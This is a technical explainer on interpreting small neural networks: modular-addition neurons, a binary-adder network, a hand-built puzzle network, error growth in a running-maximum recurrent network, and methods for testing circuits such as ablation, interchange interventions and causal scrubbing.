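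They also proved an upper limit on the error without running the network on its inputs. The curve for the part of ReLU that matters never has a slope steeper than 2. Over the width of a rectangle, it can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives limits between 48% and 70%, which are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof cannot use the fact that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. Still, any limit below 100% rules out the formula being worthless on some inputs, and deducing a network's accuracy from its weights requires guarantees of this type.

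In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. These networks had 358 groups of neurons, one for each frequency in each network. In 82% of the groups, all the measured errors were below 10%.

A formula can fit each neuron very well and still omit a term that matters to the output. The Pizza formula should describe these networks' logits, but over all inputs it had an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the Clock formula. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a small second wave in each neuron, usually with twice the main frequency. In most neurons, the main wave explained over 96% of the variance in the sum before ReLU, but the second wave's contribution to the right answer is largest when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weakest.

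### One form of neuron, after 2025

Later work has confirmed the cosine form and largely rejected the division into two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and networks without attention, each with one to four layers, on many different moduli. In nearly all the first-layer neurons, the sum before ReLU was close to the general form above, with one cosine for a and another for b. They call these simple neurons. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of such cosines and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, later layers also needed terms in cos(A + B).

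This corrects the account by Nanda and colleagues, who fitted neurons with products of waves and attributed part of the multiplication to attention. The two fits are partly compatible, because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the sums before it. Applying ReLU to a sum of two cosines produces a function that contains their products. But if attention had already done the multiplication, cos(A + B) would appear in the sum before ReLU, and in first layers it mostly does not.

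McCracken and colleagues also explain why so few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies picked at random, each contributing a wave of height 1. They prove that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a lead of 10% (δ = 0.1) and a probability of one half, this gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. The number found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. An exception is the network with one hidden layer and no embedding, like Gromov's, which learns all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number so sharply.

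They compare the result to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine a number below 91. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, moving 6 places takes a neuron's wave through exactly one cycle, so the neuron responds only to the remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, the same move covers 66/67 of a cycle, so numbers 6 apart get similar but not identical responses. In both cases, each frequency narrows down the answer, and the frequencies together identify it. The comparison unifies the earlier accounts at a general level, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the Clock and the Pizza are different.

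Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, addressed that question directly. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its sum is

(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ.

All neurons of one frequency are then mixtures of the same two numbers, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons are mixtures of the four numbers cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. Neither case can produce the Clock's point at the angle A + B.

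Evidence from trained networks supports this. Among 703 networks with one hidden layer, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had almost the same distribution of phases, mostly with φ close to ψ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type. They examined one frequency in each. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance across the neurons, as expected for a Pizza, even in the network that was supposed to be a Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

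This result concerns the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Some differences remain between the logits of Models A and B, and those logits were part of the original evidence for two algorithms. But Yip and colleagues had already found a network with constant attention whose logits looked more like the Clock's, so logits were not a reliable way to infer the steps before them.

### Grouping by frequency

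Researchers group these neurons by frequency. The near-zero incoming weights that picked out neurons 2 and 4 in M(16,10) can't distinguish groups here, because neurons in a single hidden layer receive no input from one another, so every subset is isolated. Researchers find a neuron's frequency by recording its value for every pair of inputs, taking the Fourier transform of that table and noting the strongest frequency. They can then check the grouping against the output weights. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights from the 44 neurons with frequency 14 to the logits consisted almost entirely of the sine and cosine of that frequency.

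The five neurons in M(16,10) have five different formulas, each with its own role in the calculation, while the 44 neurons share one formula and differ in their constants, mainly their phases. If their two phases match, the 44 neurons all carry the same two numbers, so each neuron makes the result more accurate but doesn't add a new quantity. Under the integral account, removing one of a hundred such neurons would remove one narrow rectangle from the approximation, but removing neuron 2 in M(16,10) would remove the stored maximum.

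### Binary digits to one quantity and back

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023), by Casey Primozic, describes another arithmetic network with waves in it. Primozic trained the 422-parameter network to add two eight-digit binary numbers and drop any ninth digit of the sum. It received each digit as −1 or +1 and had layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons. Primozic designed the first layer's activation function, which was shaped roughly like one flattened cycle of a sine wave. Primozic had expected the network to work like an electronic adder, with neurons acting as logic gates that pass a carry from digit to digit.

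Instead, the weights into the first layer roughly double from each digit to the next. One neuron has weights of about 0.41, 0.82 and 1.65 from the first three digits of each number, and nearly zero from the rest. Its bias is about −0.40. If the first digit is the lowest, as this reading requires, let S be the sum of the two numbers formed by the three lowest digits. The weighted sum is then close to

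0.41 (2S − 15).

For 5 + 6, S is 11 and the formula gives 2.87. It gives the same for 4 + 7, although the digits are different. The neuron has converted six digits into one quantity in a single step, much as a digital-to-analogue converter turns stored digits into a voltage. For a neuron that reads the m lowest digits with a smallest weight of w, the general form is

g(w (2S − 2^(m+1) + 1))

where g is the activation function.

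The wave shape of g helps the network recover the digits of the answer. In binary counting, the lowest digit changes at every step, the next at every second step and the next at every fourth. Each digit is therefore a square wave, and a smooth wave of the same period is a good first approximation to it. Primozic plotted first-layer neurons with periods of 4, 8 and 32, which match the second, third and fifth digits. The later layers combine these waves and flatten their tops, which pushes the outputs towards −1 and +1. The network does not need to pass carries from digit to digit, because it represents the sum as a quantity before extracting any digits. When Primozic retrained the network with an ordinary sine in the first layer, it worked similarly.

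Some digits needed a wave that no single neuron supplied. In Primozic's version with sines, the network formed −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6), which closely resembles sin(x/2 + π), and he wondered whether this was a coincidence. The first term, −sin(x/2), is exactly sin(x/2 + π). The other two terms nearly cancel near zero, and their sum stays below a quarter of the first term's amplitude for x between −9 and 9, but the resemblance fails further out.

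The network added correctly on all 32,385 input pairs in Primozic's check. The weights are neat partly because he repeatedly rounded any weight close to a simple value such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 during training. But rounding cannot explain why the weights double, because he did not round 0.41, 0.82 and 1.65 to such values, and each of these is also about twice the one before.

### A formula put there by hand

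A formula for a network built by hand can be exact from the start. The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle, with all its weights visible. It has about 2,500 layers with weights and outputs 0 for almost every input. Alex, a student who solved the puzzle, noticed at once that the weights in the last layer were whole numbers, which suggested that the network had not been trained.

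The last two layers compare 16 whole numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and its target x, three neurons and their output weights compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If v is below x, all three terms are 0. If v equals x, only the last term is positive, and the result is 1. If v exceeds x by a whole number d, the result is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. The expression therefore tests whether v equals x. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if every number matches.

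This relies on v being a whole number. If v were half a unit above x, the result would be 0.5. The expression is also flat unless v is within one unit of x, so a search that adjusts the input a little at a time has no slope to follow outside that range. Training also works by small adjustments and would have had the same difficulty finding these weights.

The formula is exact and complete for the last two layers, and deriving it was the easy part of the puzzle. It gives the 16 numbers those layers require, but not the input that would produce them. To find that input, Alex had to trace the thousands of earlier layers.

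## How the approximation error grows

Jane Street's formula is exact because a person chose whole numbers for the weights. Training only gets close to such numbers, so the formulas for M(16,10) describe a network slightly different from the trained one. ARC acknowledges that it has not dealt with this error, which matters more for the more complex neurons.

The error has three sources. The weights inside the group are not exactly 1 or −1, neurons outside the group add a small input to it, and each neuron added later inherits the errors of the neurons it depends on. ARC's post gives only rounded weights, so the error sizes in the examples below are invented to illustrate how errors behave and are not measurements of M(16,10).

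### A stored maximum that fades

Suppose both weights into neuron 2 are 1 − e instead of 1, and the weights into neuron 4 are exact. The sum s of neurons 2 and 4 then follows

s(t+1) = (1 − e) s(t) + ReLU(x(t) − s(t)),

which the identity used for the exact formulas turns into

s(t+1) = max(x(t), s(t)) − e s(t).

At each step, the pair correctly selects the larger of the new number x(t) and its stored value s(t), but the result is too low by e s(t). If the new number is larger, the result is x(t) − e s(t). Earlier errors disappear with the old maximum, so the only remaining error is e s(t). If the new number is smaller, the result is (1 − e) s(t), and the stored value keeps shrinking by the same factor at each step until a larger number arrives.

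With e = 0.02, the sequence used earlier gives these values:

| t | Number just read | True maximum R(t) | Stored value s(t) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.190 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.166 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.977 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.937 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.898 | 0.102 |

The shortfall drops when the 2.0 arrives and then grows again. The worst case occurs when the maximum arrives first and only much smaller numbers follow. By the tenth step, that maximum has faded nine times, to 0.98⁹ or about 83% of its original value. No sequence does worse, because s(t) is always at least (1 − e)^(t−1) times the true maximum, which can be shown by induction.

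A weight slightly above 1 makes the stored value grow. With a weight of 1.02 instead of 0.98, a maximum read at the first step grows to 1.02⁹, or about 120%, of its true value by the tenth step. An overestimate is harder to correct than an underestimate because only a number above the inflated value can reset the stored value, whereas a later number close to the true maximum can raise a stored value that is too low.

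The loss repeats because neuron 2 feeds its own value back to itself. Rescaling cannot remove this effect because it leaves self-weights unchanged. Errors in the weights into neuron 4 are less harmful. If neuron 4's self-weight were −1.02 and all other weights were exact, the network would store a new maximum as x(t) − 0.02 h₄(t). This differs from x(t) only when two new maxima arrive in a row, and the error then stays the same size until the next new maximum.

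Neuroscientists call a similar difficulty the fine-tuning problem. A continuous attractor is a continuous range of states in which a network can rest, which lets it store any value in the range. The exact pair has such a range, because it can rest at any positive maximum. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys the range. In a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights left only 2 to 12 separate resting states. The network drifts towards those states slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the change, so the memory remains usable for a limited time. The paper's theorem concerns bounded ranges in continuous time, but the recursion leads to the same conclusion for the pair. With e = 0.02, a stored maximum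 eventually fades to zero, but it takes about 35 steps to lose half its value, and M(16,10) stops after ten numbers.

The invented value of 0.02 for e may be too high. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a trained network that stores where a target appeared, with a maximum drift speed of about 0.0001 to 0.001. That network has a different design and different units, so its drift speed can't be converted into a value of e. If e were 0.001, the pair would still hold 99.1% of a first-place maximum at the end.

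One could estimate the real e from the fit that a reader of ARC's post made for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. With the rounded weights, neuron 7's coefficient a(d) for the running maximum is 1 regardless of the maximum's age d, but if the memory fades, the coefficient would be roughly (1 − e)^d. The fit's high R² doesn't show that e is small, because the fitted coefficients could have adjusted to match any fading.

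### Leakage that always pushes the same way

The second source of error is input from the other neurons. Their activations are never negative, so leakage through one weight always has the sign of that weight and cannot average out over time as random noise would. Leakage through a positive weight can, however, cancel leakage through a negative one.

Let ℓ₂(t) and ℓ₄(t) be the total leakage into neurons 2 and 4 at step t, and take the pair's own weights as exact. As long as the sum into neuron 2 stays positive,

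s(t+1) = max(s(t), x(t) + ℓ₄(t)) + ℓ₂(t).

Leakage into neuron 4 acts like a small error in reading the new number. Leakage into neuron 2 goes straight into the memory, at every step. If ℓ₂ and ℓ₄ never exceed L₂ and L₄ in size, the error in s after t steps is at most

L₄ + (t − 1) L₂.

The factor is t − 1 because every neuron starts at zero and nothing leaks at the first step. The bound relies on taking a maximum never enlarging an error. If two numbers are each off by at most 0.1, their maximum is also off by at most 0.1.

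Suppose an outside neuron feeds neuron 2 through a weight of 0.01, and its activation averages 0.5 and never exceeds 2. L₂ is then 0.02, and the error after ten steps is at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. At the average activation, the leakage adds 0.005 per step, which totals 0.045 after ten steps if the maximum came first. Errors of 0.005 with random signs would typically add up to only 0.015. If the same weight led into neuron 4 instead, the error would never exceed 0.02, however long the sequence.

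The leakage measure defined earlier compares outside input with a neuron's typical activation, so it gives both weights the same score if the two neurons have the same typical activation. For the running maximum, however, the weight into neuron 2 is potentially nine times more harmful.

The first two sources can also offset each other. With e = 0.02 and a stored maximum of 2, fading removes 0.04 per step, and a positive leakage of 0.04 would hold the value steady. Training adjusts all the weights together, so it could well produce some of this compensation. Adding separate bounds for each source would then overstate the error.

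### Errors passed on to neuron 1

Neuron 1 adds neurons 2, 4 and 6, subtracts neuron 7 and the new input, and so receives four approximate quantities. Take e = 0.02 again, with exact weights into neurons 4, 6, 7 and 1 and no leakage. After the seven numbers in the table above, the activations are:

| Neuron | Formula | With e = 0.02 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.898 | −5% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
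| 7 | 1.6 | 1.537 | −4% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.537 | −4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.704 | −12% |

Neuron 1 has the largest relative error even though its own weights have no error. One step earlier, its inputs from neurons 2, 6 and 7 were too low by 0.063, 0.057 and 0.023. The first two errors lower neuron 1's value and the third, which is subtracted, raises it, for a total error of −0.097. Most of the large quantities in neuron 1's sum cancel, as they must for the formula to work, but their errors cancel only in part. An error of about 0.1 is large relative to the small remainder.

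Inaccurate weights into neuron 1 would add to this error. If all four of its recurrent weights were off by 2% in the worst direction, its activation would be off by about another 0.06, bringing the total error to about 20%. Another neuron built from neuron 1 in the same way would inherit all of neuron 1's error and add its own. In the chain of leave-one-out maxima, the error can grow roughly in proportion to the number of links, which is one reason for ARC's remark about the more complex neurons.

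However, a large error in an activation does not always corrupt the information that can be decoded from it. After ten numbers, the difference between neurons 7 and 1 should be zero unless the largest number is at position 7. If the largest number arrived well before that, the fading affects both neurons equally and the difference is still exactly zero. Errors that reach two neurons from the same source can cancel this way. Errors in neuron 1's own weights do not affect neuron 7, so they make the difference nonzero and falsely suggest that the largest number is at position 7.

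### When an error switches a neuron on or off

ReLU is continuous and its slope is never more than 1, so an error in a neuron's input sum changes its activation by at most the same amount. However, a small error can still change whether the activation indicates that something is true or false.

Suppose the network reads 2.0, then eight much smaller numbers, and finally 1.8. With e = 0.02, the pair's stored value has fallen to 1.70 when the 1.8 arrives. Neuron 4 should stay off because 1.8 is not a record, but it switches on at about 0.10. Neuron 7 should be at 0.20 but is off. Under the exact formulas, neuron 4 is active after the tenth number only if that number is the largest. The correct answer is position 9, since 1.8 is the second-largest number, but a network that treated 1.8 as the largest would answer position 0. Other neurons may supply evidence that 1.8 is not the largest.

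A weight above 1 causes the opposite mistake. With a weight of 1.02, the stored 2.0 grows to 2.34 before the last number, so neuron 4 would miss a record of 2.2.

Such near-ties are uncommon but not negligible. With e = 0.02, the stored value is on average about 8% too low just before the last of ten Gaussian numbers. That last number falls between the stored and the true maximum in roughly 1% of sequences, compared with the trained network's overall error rate of 4.7%.

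A switch also changes the error calculation, because the matrix that carries an error through the later steps is valid for only one activation pattern. Keane found that neurons switch relatively rarely as the positions and sizes of the two largest numbers vary. However, his simplified inputs have zeros in the other eight places, so they contain no near-ties between those eight numbers and the stored values.

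### Worst-case bounds and average errors

For the fading memory, the worst-case loss after ten steps is 17%, and the average loss is 8.5%. The average is taken over the ten equally likely positions of the largest number, which has faded between zero and nine times. This average leaves out the small error made when the maximum arrives and any increase in the stored value from later numbers. The gap between the worst case and the average is wider in the leakage example, where the bound is 0.18 and the average is about 0.03.

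A worst-case bound holds for every input, including rare ones and ones chosen to cause trouble. To do so, it must assume that all the errors are in the most harmful direction at once. In the example with neuron 1, that assumption gives a bound of 0.143, while the actual error was 0.097, and the excess grows as more parts combine. The bounds that Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition far exceeded the actual errors for the same reason.

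Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task close to that of neurons 2 and 4. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to construct computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on accuracy. For the parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, they had to assume the values that would lower accuracy the most, which they call a pessimal ablation.

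| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.92% (the true value) | 2⁴⁷ |
| treat the model's main paths separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| the same, without one of the refinements | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Some shorter proofs guarantee accuracies of only a few in a million. Yet the parts of the model covered by worst-case assumptions can be harmless in practice. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They identify the build-up of errors with no known structure as a key obstacle to short proofs.

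An average over the input distribution suits ARC's question better, because the accuracy of M(16,10) is itself an average over Gaussian sequences. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates the average output of wide layered networks with random weights without running them, and does so more accurately than sampling. M(16,10) is neither wide nor random, and Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described estimates of this kind for small trained models as surprisingly difficult.

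An average error applies only to the distribution of inputs it was computed over. On sequences that always start with their largest number, the fading pair would lose close to 17% every time. A small average error in the activations also doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because an error of 0.05 is harmless when the two largest numbers are 0.5 apart but can reverse the answer when they are 0.02 apart. Estimating the loss of accuracy requires knowing how large the errors are on sequences with near-ties, and whether the errors in different neurons cancel on those sequences.

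## Testing whether the group is self-contained

Anyone can download M(16,10), run it and measure how far its five neurons depart from ARC's formulas. Three claims about a group of neurons are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measurement:

- Isolation: the group's activations depend on the network's input and not on neurons outside the group.
- Fit: the formulas match the activations.
- Sufficiency: the group can do the network's task alone.

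ARC claims approximate isolation and approximate fit for neurons 2 and 4. It does not claim sufficiency.

A group can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the pair received nothing from outside, but the weights into neuron 2 were 0.9 instead of 1. A maximum that arrived at the first step would fade to 39% of its value by the tenth, so the formulas would fit badly. In the earlier example, the formula fits only because leakage from other neurons replaces exactly what a stored maximum of 2 loses by fading. Without that leakage, the 2 would fall to 1.67 over nine steps.

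*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) similarly uses separate tests for whether a circuit in a language model preserves the model's behaviour, how far it localises that behaviour, and whether it is minimal. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from the research literature.

### Cutting the connections from outside

The test for isolation removes the leakage and checks whether the group notices.

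1. Run M(16,10) on, say, 10,000 Gaussian sequences and record the five neurons' activations at every step.
2. Set the 55 weights into these five neurons from the other eleven to zero. Leave every other weight alone.
3. Run the same sequences again and record the same activations.
4. For each neuron and each step, divide the typical change by the neuron's typical activation.

The group fails if any of these ratios exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 5%. A ratio that climbs steadily from step to step is also a warning, because it means that leakage into neuron 2 is accumulating and the group would fail on a longer sequence. To test neurons 2 and 4 alone, one cuts the 28 weights into them instead.

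After the cut, the five neurons form a complete network with 5 input weights and 25 recurrent weights, so the second run can leave out the other eleven neurons. The invented pair with the helpful leakage would fail this test because its stored maximum would start to fade.

The network's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure here, because the group's activations could change without affecting it if the other neurons are insensitive to the change.

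### Comparing formulas with activations

One tests the fit by comparing each formula's value with the neuron's activation in the unaltered network on the same input. ARC's formulas contain no constants estimated from activations, so they can't be overfitted to a particular sample. Testing on fresh inputs matters more for formulas whose coefficients were estimated from data, such as a reader's fit for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8.

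Inputs unlike the training data are a harder test, but the order and proportions of the numbers have to change. Scaling up all the numbers doesn't help, because the activations and formulas grow in proportion and the relative errors stay the same. A sequence that starts with its largest number gives the stored maximum the most time to fade. A rising sequence keeps neuron 4 on at every step, which rarely happens with random numbers. Sequences of twenty numbers are also useful, because the hidden neurons' activations can still be compared beyond the tenth position, even though the output layer has no logits there.

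The formula fails if its error is large in any of these groups, even if the overall average is small. Suppose we used neuron 7's formula for neuron 6. After ten numbers, the formula would be wrong only if the largest number is at position 8. For exact neurons and Gaussian inputs, it would still have an R² of about 0.96, although it would be off by 0.54 on average in the sequences where it fails. A fair test therefore includes a separate error for each position of the largest number.

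### Putting the formulas into the running network

A small error in a formula may have no effect on the network's answers, or it may ruin them. To find out which, one can replace the neurons with their formulas while the network runs. At every step, a program computes the five formulas from the numbers read so far and overwrites the five activations with the results. The other eleven neurons then update as usual, and the output layer produces its answer.

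The original and altered networks should be tested on the same sequences. With separate samples of 10,000, their accuracies would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points by chance alone. Counting how many individual answers change also helps, because the altered network could make as many mistakes as the original, but on different sequences.

A substantial fall from 95.3% would be a failure, but an ambiguous one, because training adjusted the other eleven neurons to the five neurons' actual activations. If neuron 2's activation is usually a little below the true maximum, the other neurons may rely on that, and using the exact maximum could make the network's answers worse. A small fall is convincing only if the test can detect a bad formula. A useful control is to deliberately replace neuron 6's formula with neuron 7's. If accuracy hardly changes, the test provides little evidence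 about neuron 6.

This replacement shows whether the formulas can stand in for the neurons, but not whether the group is sufficient, because the other eleven neurons still contribute to the output. A test of sufficiency has to remove those contributions and train or choose the best possible output weights for the remaining neurons.

The formulas predict the result for the pair. After ten numbers, neurons 2 and 4 indicate the largest of the first nine and how far the tenth exceeds it, if it does. If the tenth is the largest, the second-largest is equally likely to be at any of the other nine positions. If the tenth isn't the largest, the best guess for the second-largest is the tenth position, which is right one time in nine. Therefore no output layer could do much better than 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A similar calculation for all five neurons gives a limit of about 19%.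 The group supplies useful quantities but is far from solving the task.

ARC's post reports no results from any of these tests, so the sizes of the errors remain unknown.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all three "total" ablations because the replacement carries no information about the current input.

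The three can give very different answers. ARC's formulas let us calculate how much each one typically changes neurons 2 and 4 after ten Gaussian numbers, measured as a root mean square:

| Replacement | Change in neuron 2 | Change in neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| mean | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| value from another sequence | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Zero is by far the most disruptive choice for neuron 2. The neuron's average activation at that point is about 1.49, and it should be at 0 only if the first nine numbers were all negative, which happens in one sequence out of 512. Much of the damage from zero ablation would come from this unusual value rather than the loss of information. Zero is ordinary for neuron 4, because the last number isn't a record nine times out of ten. Its mean of 0.05 is the unusual value, since the neuron is usually at 0 and is at about 0.54 when it is on.

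*Causal scrubbing*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, favors resampling in an appendix, on the grounds that zero and mean ablation take a model "off distribution in an unprincipled manner". Resampling gives each neuron a value that it takes on a real input, but it can still produce impossible combinations. For example, according to the formulas, neurons 4 and 7 are never on together, but resampling can turn both on if neuron 4's value comes from a sequence that ended in a record and neuron 7's comes from one that didn't.

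In a recurrent network, the timing of the replacement also matters. Replacing neuron 2 once, at step five, changes the number the pair stores from then on, while replacing it at every step leaves the pair with no memory of its own.

### Why removing almost any neuron hurts

Keane found that removing almost any neuron of M(16,10) badly hurts the model's accuracy, as reported in the comments on ARC's post. This is compatible with isolation, because the damage spreads through the removed neuron's outgoing connections, which isolation doesn't restrict.

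The rounded weights let us trace the effects of zeroing neuron 2. If the input sequence is 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and neuron 2 is held at zero throughout, the pair loses its maximum after one step. When the 0.4 arrives, neuron 4 goes to 0.4, as it would for a new maximum, and neuron 7 falls from 1.6 to 0. Every neuron that depends on these two then receives incorrect inputs.

If the group is isolated, removing neuron 9 instead should leave the activations of all five neurons in the group almost unchanged. The network may still fail, because its output also depends on neuron 9. Keane's result is about accuracy, which can fall whether the group is isolated or depends on its neighbours, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Recording the group's activations during the same ablations would distinguish them.

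His finding does count against sufficiency, because if nearly every neuron is needed, no small group can perform the whole task alone. This conclusion depends somewhat on his method, though. He doesn't say in his comment what he replaced each neuron's output with, and using zeros could itself cause some of the damage.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Ablation shows that a neuron matters, but not what quantity it carries. To test that, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace some neurons' activations with those from another input. If the neurons carry a particular quantity, the network should then behave as though that quantity had its value from the other input.

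Suppose the inputs 0.5, −0.3, 1.2 leave neuron 2 of M(16,10) at 0.5 and neuron 4 at 0.7. In a donor run, the inputs 2.0, 0.1, 0.4 leave the same neurons at 2.0 and 0. We copy the donor's values into the first run and then input 0.8. If the pair stores the running maximum, neuron 7 should now be at 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. Without the swap, it would be at 0.4.

We have to copy both neurons together. If we copied only neuron 2, the pair would hold 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7, a maximum that neither sequence contained.

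The reverse swap tests whether the pair is isolated from the other fourteen neurons. We copy the donor's activations into those fourteen and leave the pair alone. The pair should continue with its own maximum of 1.2. Unlike cutting the weights, this leaves the network's parameters intact and gives the outside neurons values that occur together in an actual run.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory for such tests. An algorithm describes a network correctly if translating the network's state into the algorithm's terms and then running one step of the algorithm gives the same result as running one step of the network and then translating. For the pair, the translation adds neurons 2 and 4, and the algorithm's step takes the larger of the stored number and the new one. ARC's induction proves that both orders give the same result for the rounded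 weights.

### Thirty networks that compute parity

*Same behavior, different mechanism* applied interchange interventions to every possible set of hidden units in thirty small gated recurrent networks, which learn how much of each hidden unit to overwrite at each step. Each network had six hidden units and learned to compute running parity, which means reporting after every digit of a binary sequence whether the number of ones so far was odd.

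In each test, the network read three digits and, in a separate run, three donor digits. The chosen units then took their values from the donor run, and the network read three more digits. For example, suppose the first three digits are 110 (an even number of ones), the donor digits are 100 (an odd number), and the final digits are 010. The sequence 110010 has an odd number of ones, but a successful swap makes the network answer "even", as it would for 100010.

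There are 512 combinations of three such triples and 64 sets of units, few enough to calculate every success rate exactly. A threshold of 0.9 gives the counts already mentioned, which are usually three units, sometimes two and once four. This threshold is less strict than it looks because both beginnings have the same parity in half of the combinations, so even swapping no units succeeds about half the time. A set that always succeeds when the parities match can pass while failing in almost a fifth of the other combinations.

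"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning in this experiment. The chosen set only has to carry the parity, not do the task alone, because the other units keep running after the swap. By that standard, neurons 2 and 4 could be sufficient for the running maximum in M(16,10), even though they could find the second-largest number only about 11% of the time. The test also doesn't show that the set is isolated from the other units, since two units might carry the parity and still need the other four to update it.

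One of the networks whose count changed during training went from four units to three. Counts also differ between language models with nearly equal accuracy. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three attention heads to work out which of two people receives an object, while five models of the same architecture, trained with different random seeds, each needed two. In each of these five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed.

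Another problem is that the best of many sets may have scored well by luck. When the same paper evaluated all candidates on 100 prompts and reported the best, the method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. Anyone who finds a group in M(16,10) by searching with interventions should check it on new sequences. ARC found its pair in the weights, so its choice didn't depend on a lucky score.

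### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that many details do not matter, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests this. The researcher first states what information each part of the network carries. The method then replaces that part's activations with those from another input for which this information is the same. Parts said to carry nothing relevant can receive activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

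If neurons 2 and 4 carry only the running maximum, we should be able to exchange their activations between the sequences 0.5, −0.3, 1.2 and 1.2, −0.3, 0.5 without affecting other neurons, because both sequences have a maximum of 1.2. When the next number is 0.8, neuron 7 is correctly at 0.4 with either set of activations. But neuron 6 takes input from neuron 2 alone, which is at 0.5 in one sequence and 1.2 in the other. In the sequence where neuron 2 was at 0.5, the exchange raises neuron 6 from 0 to 0.4.

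The hypothesis is therefore incomplete, because the pair carries both the running maximum and the running maximum one step earlier. If the sequences agree on both, the exchange does not affect any of the five neurons. Random Gaussian sequences almost never match exactly, but we can construct matches by keeping each number that sets a new maximum and redrawing the others below the maximum so far.

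Passing this test does not prove that the group is self-contained. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found that a false hypothesis can pass when the structure of the task makes the effects of resampling cancel out. A hypothesis that is too vague can also pass if it gives the same outputs as the true one. A commenter replied that writing down exactly which parts of the network each claim covers solves this second problem. For M(16,10), that would mean making separate claims about neurons 2 and 4 and checking both, instead of checking only the final answer.

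### Many explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such tests don't lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits by deleting neurons and connections and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched the activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labellings on average.

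They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for neurons that implement them. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Wider networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

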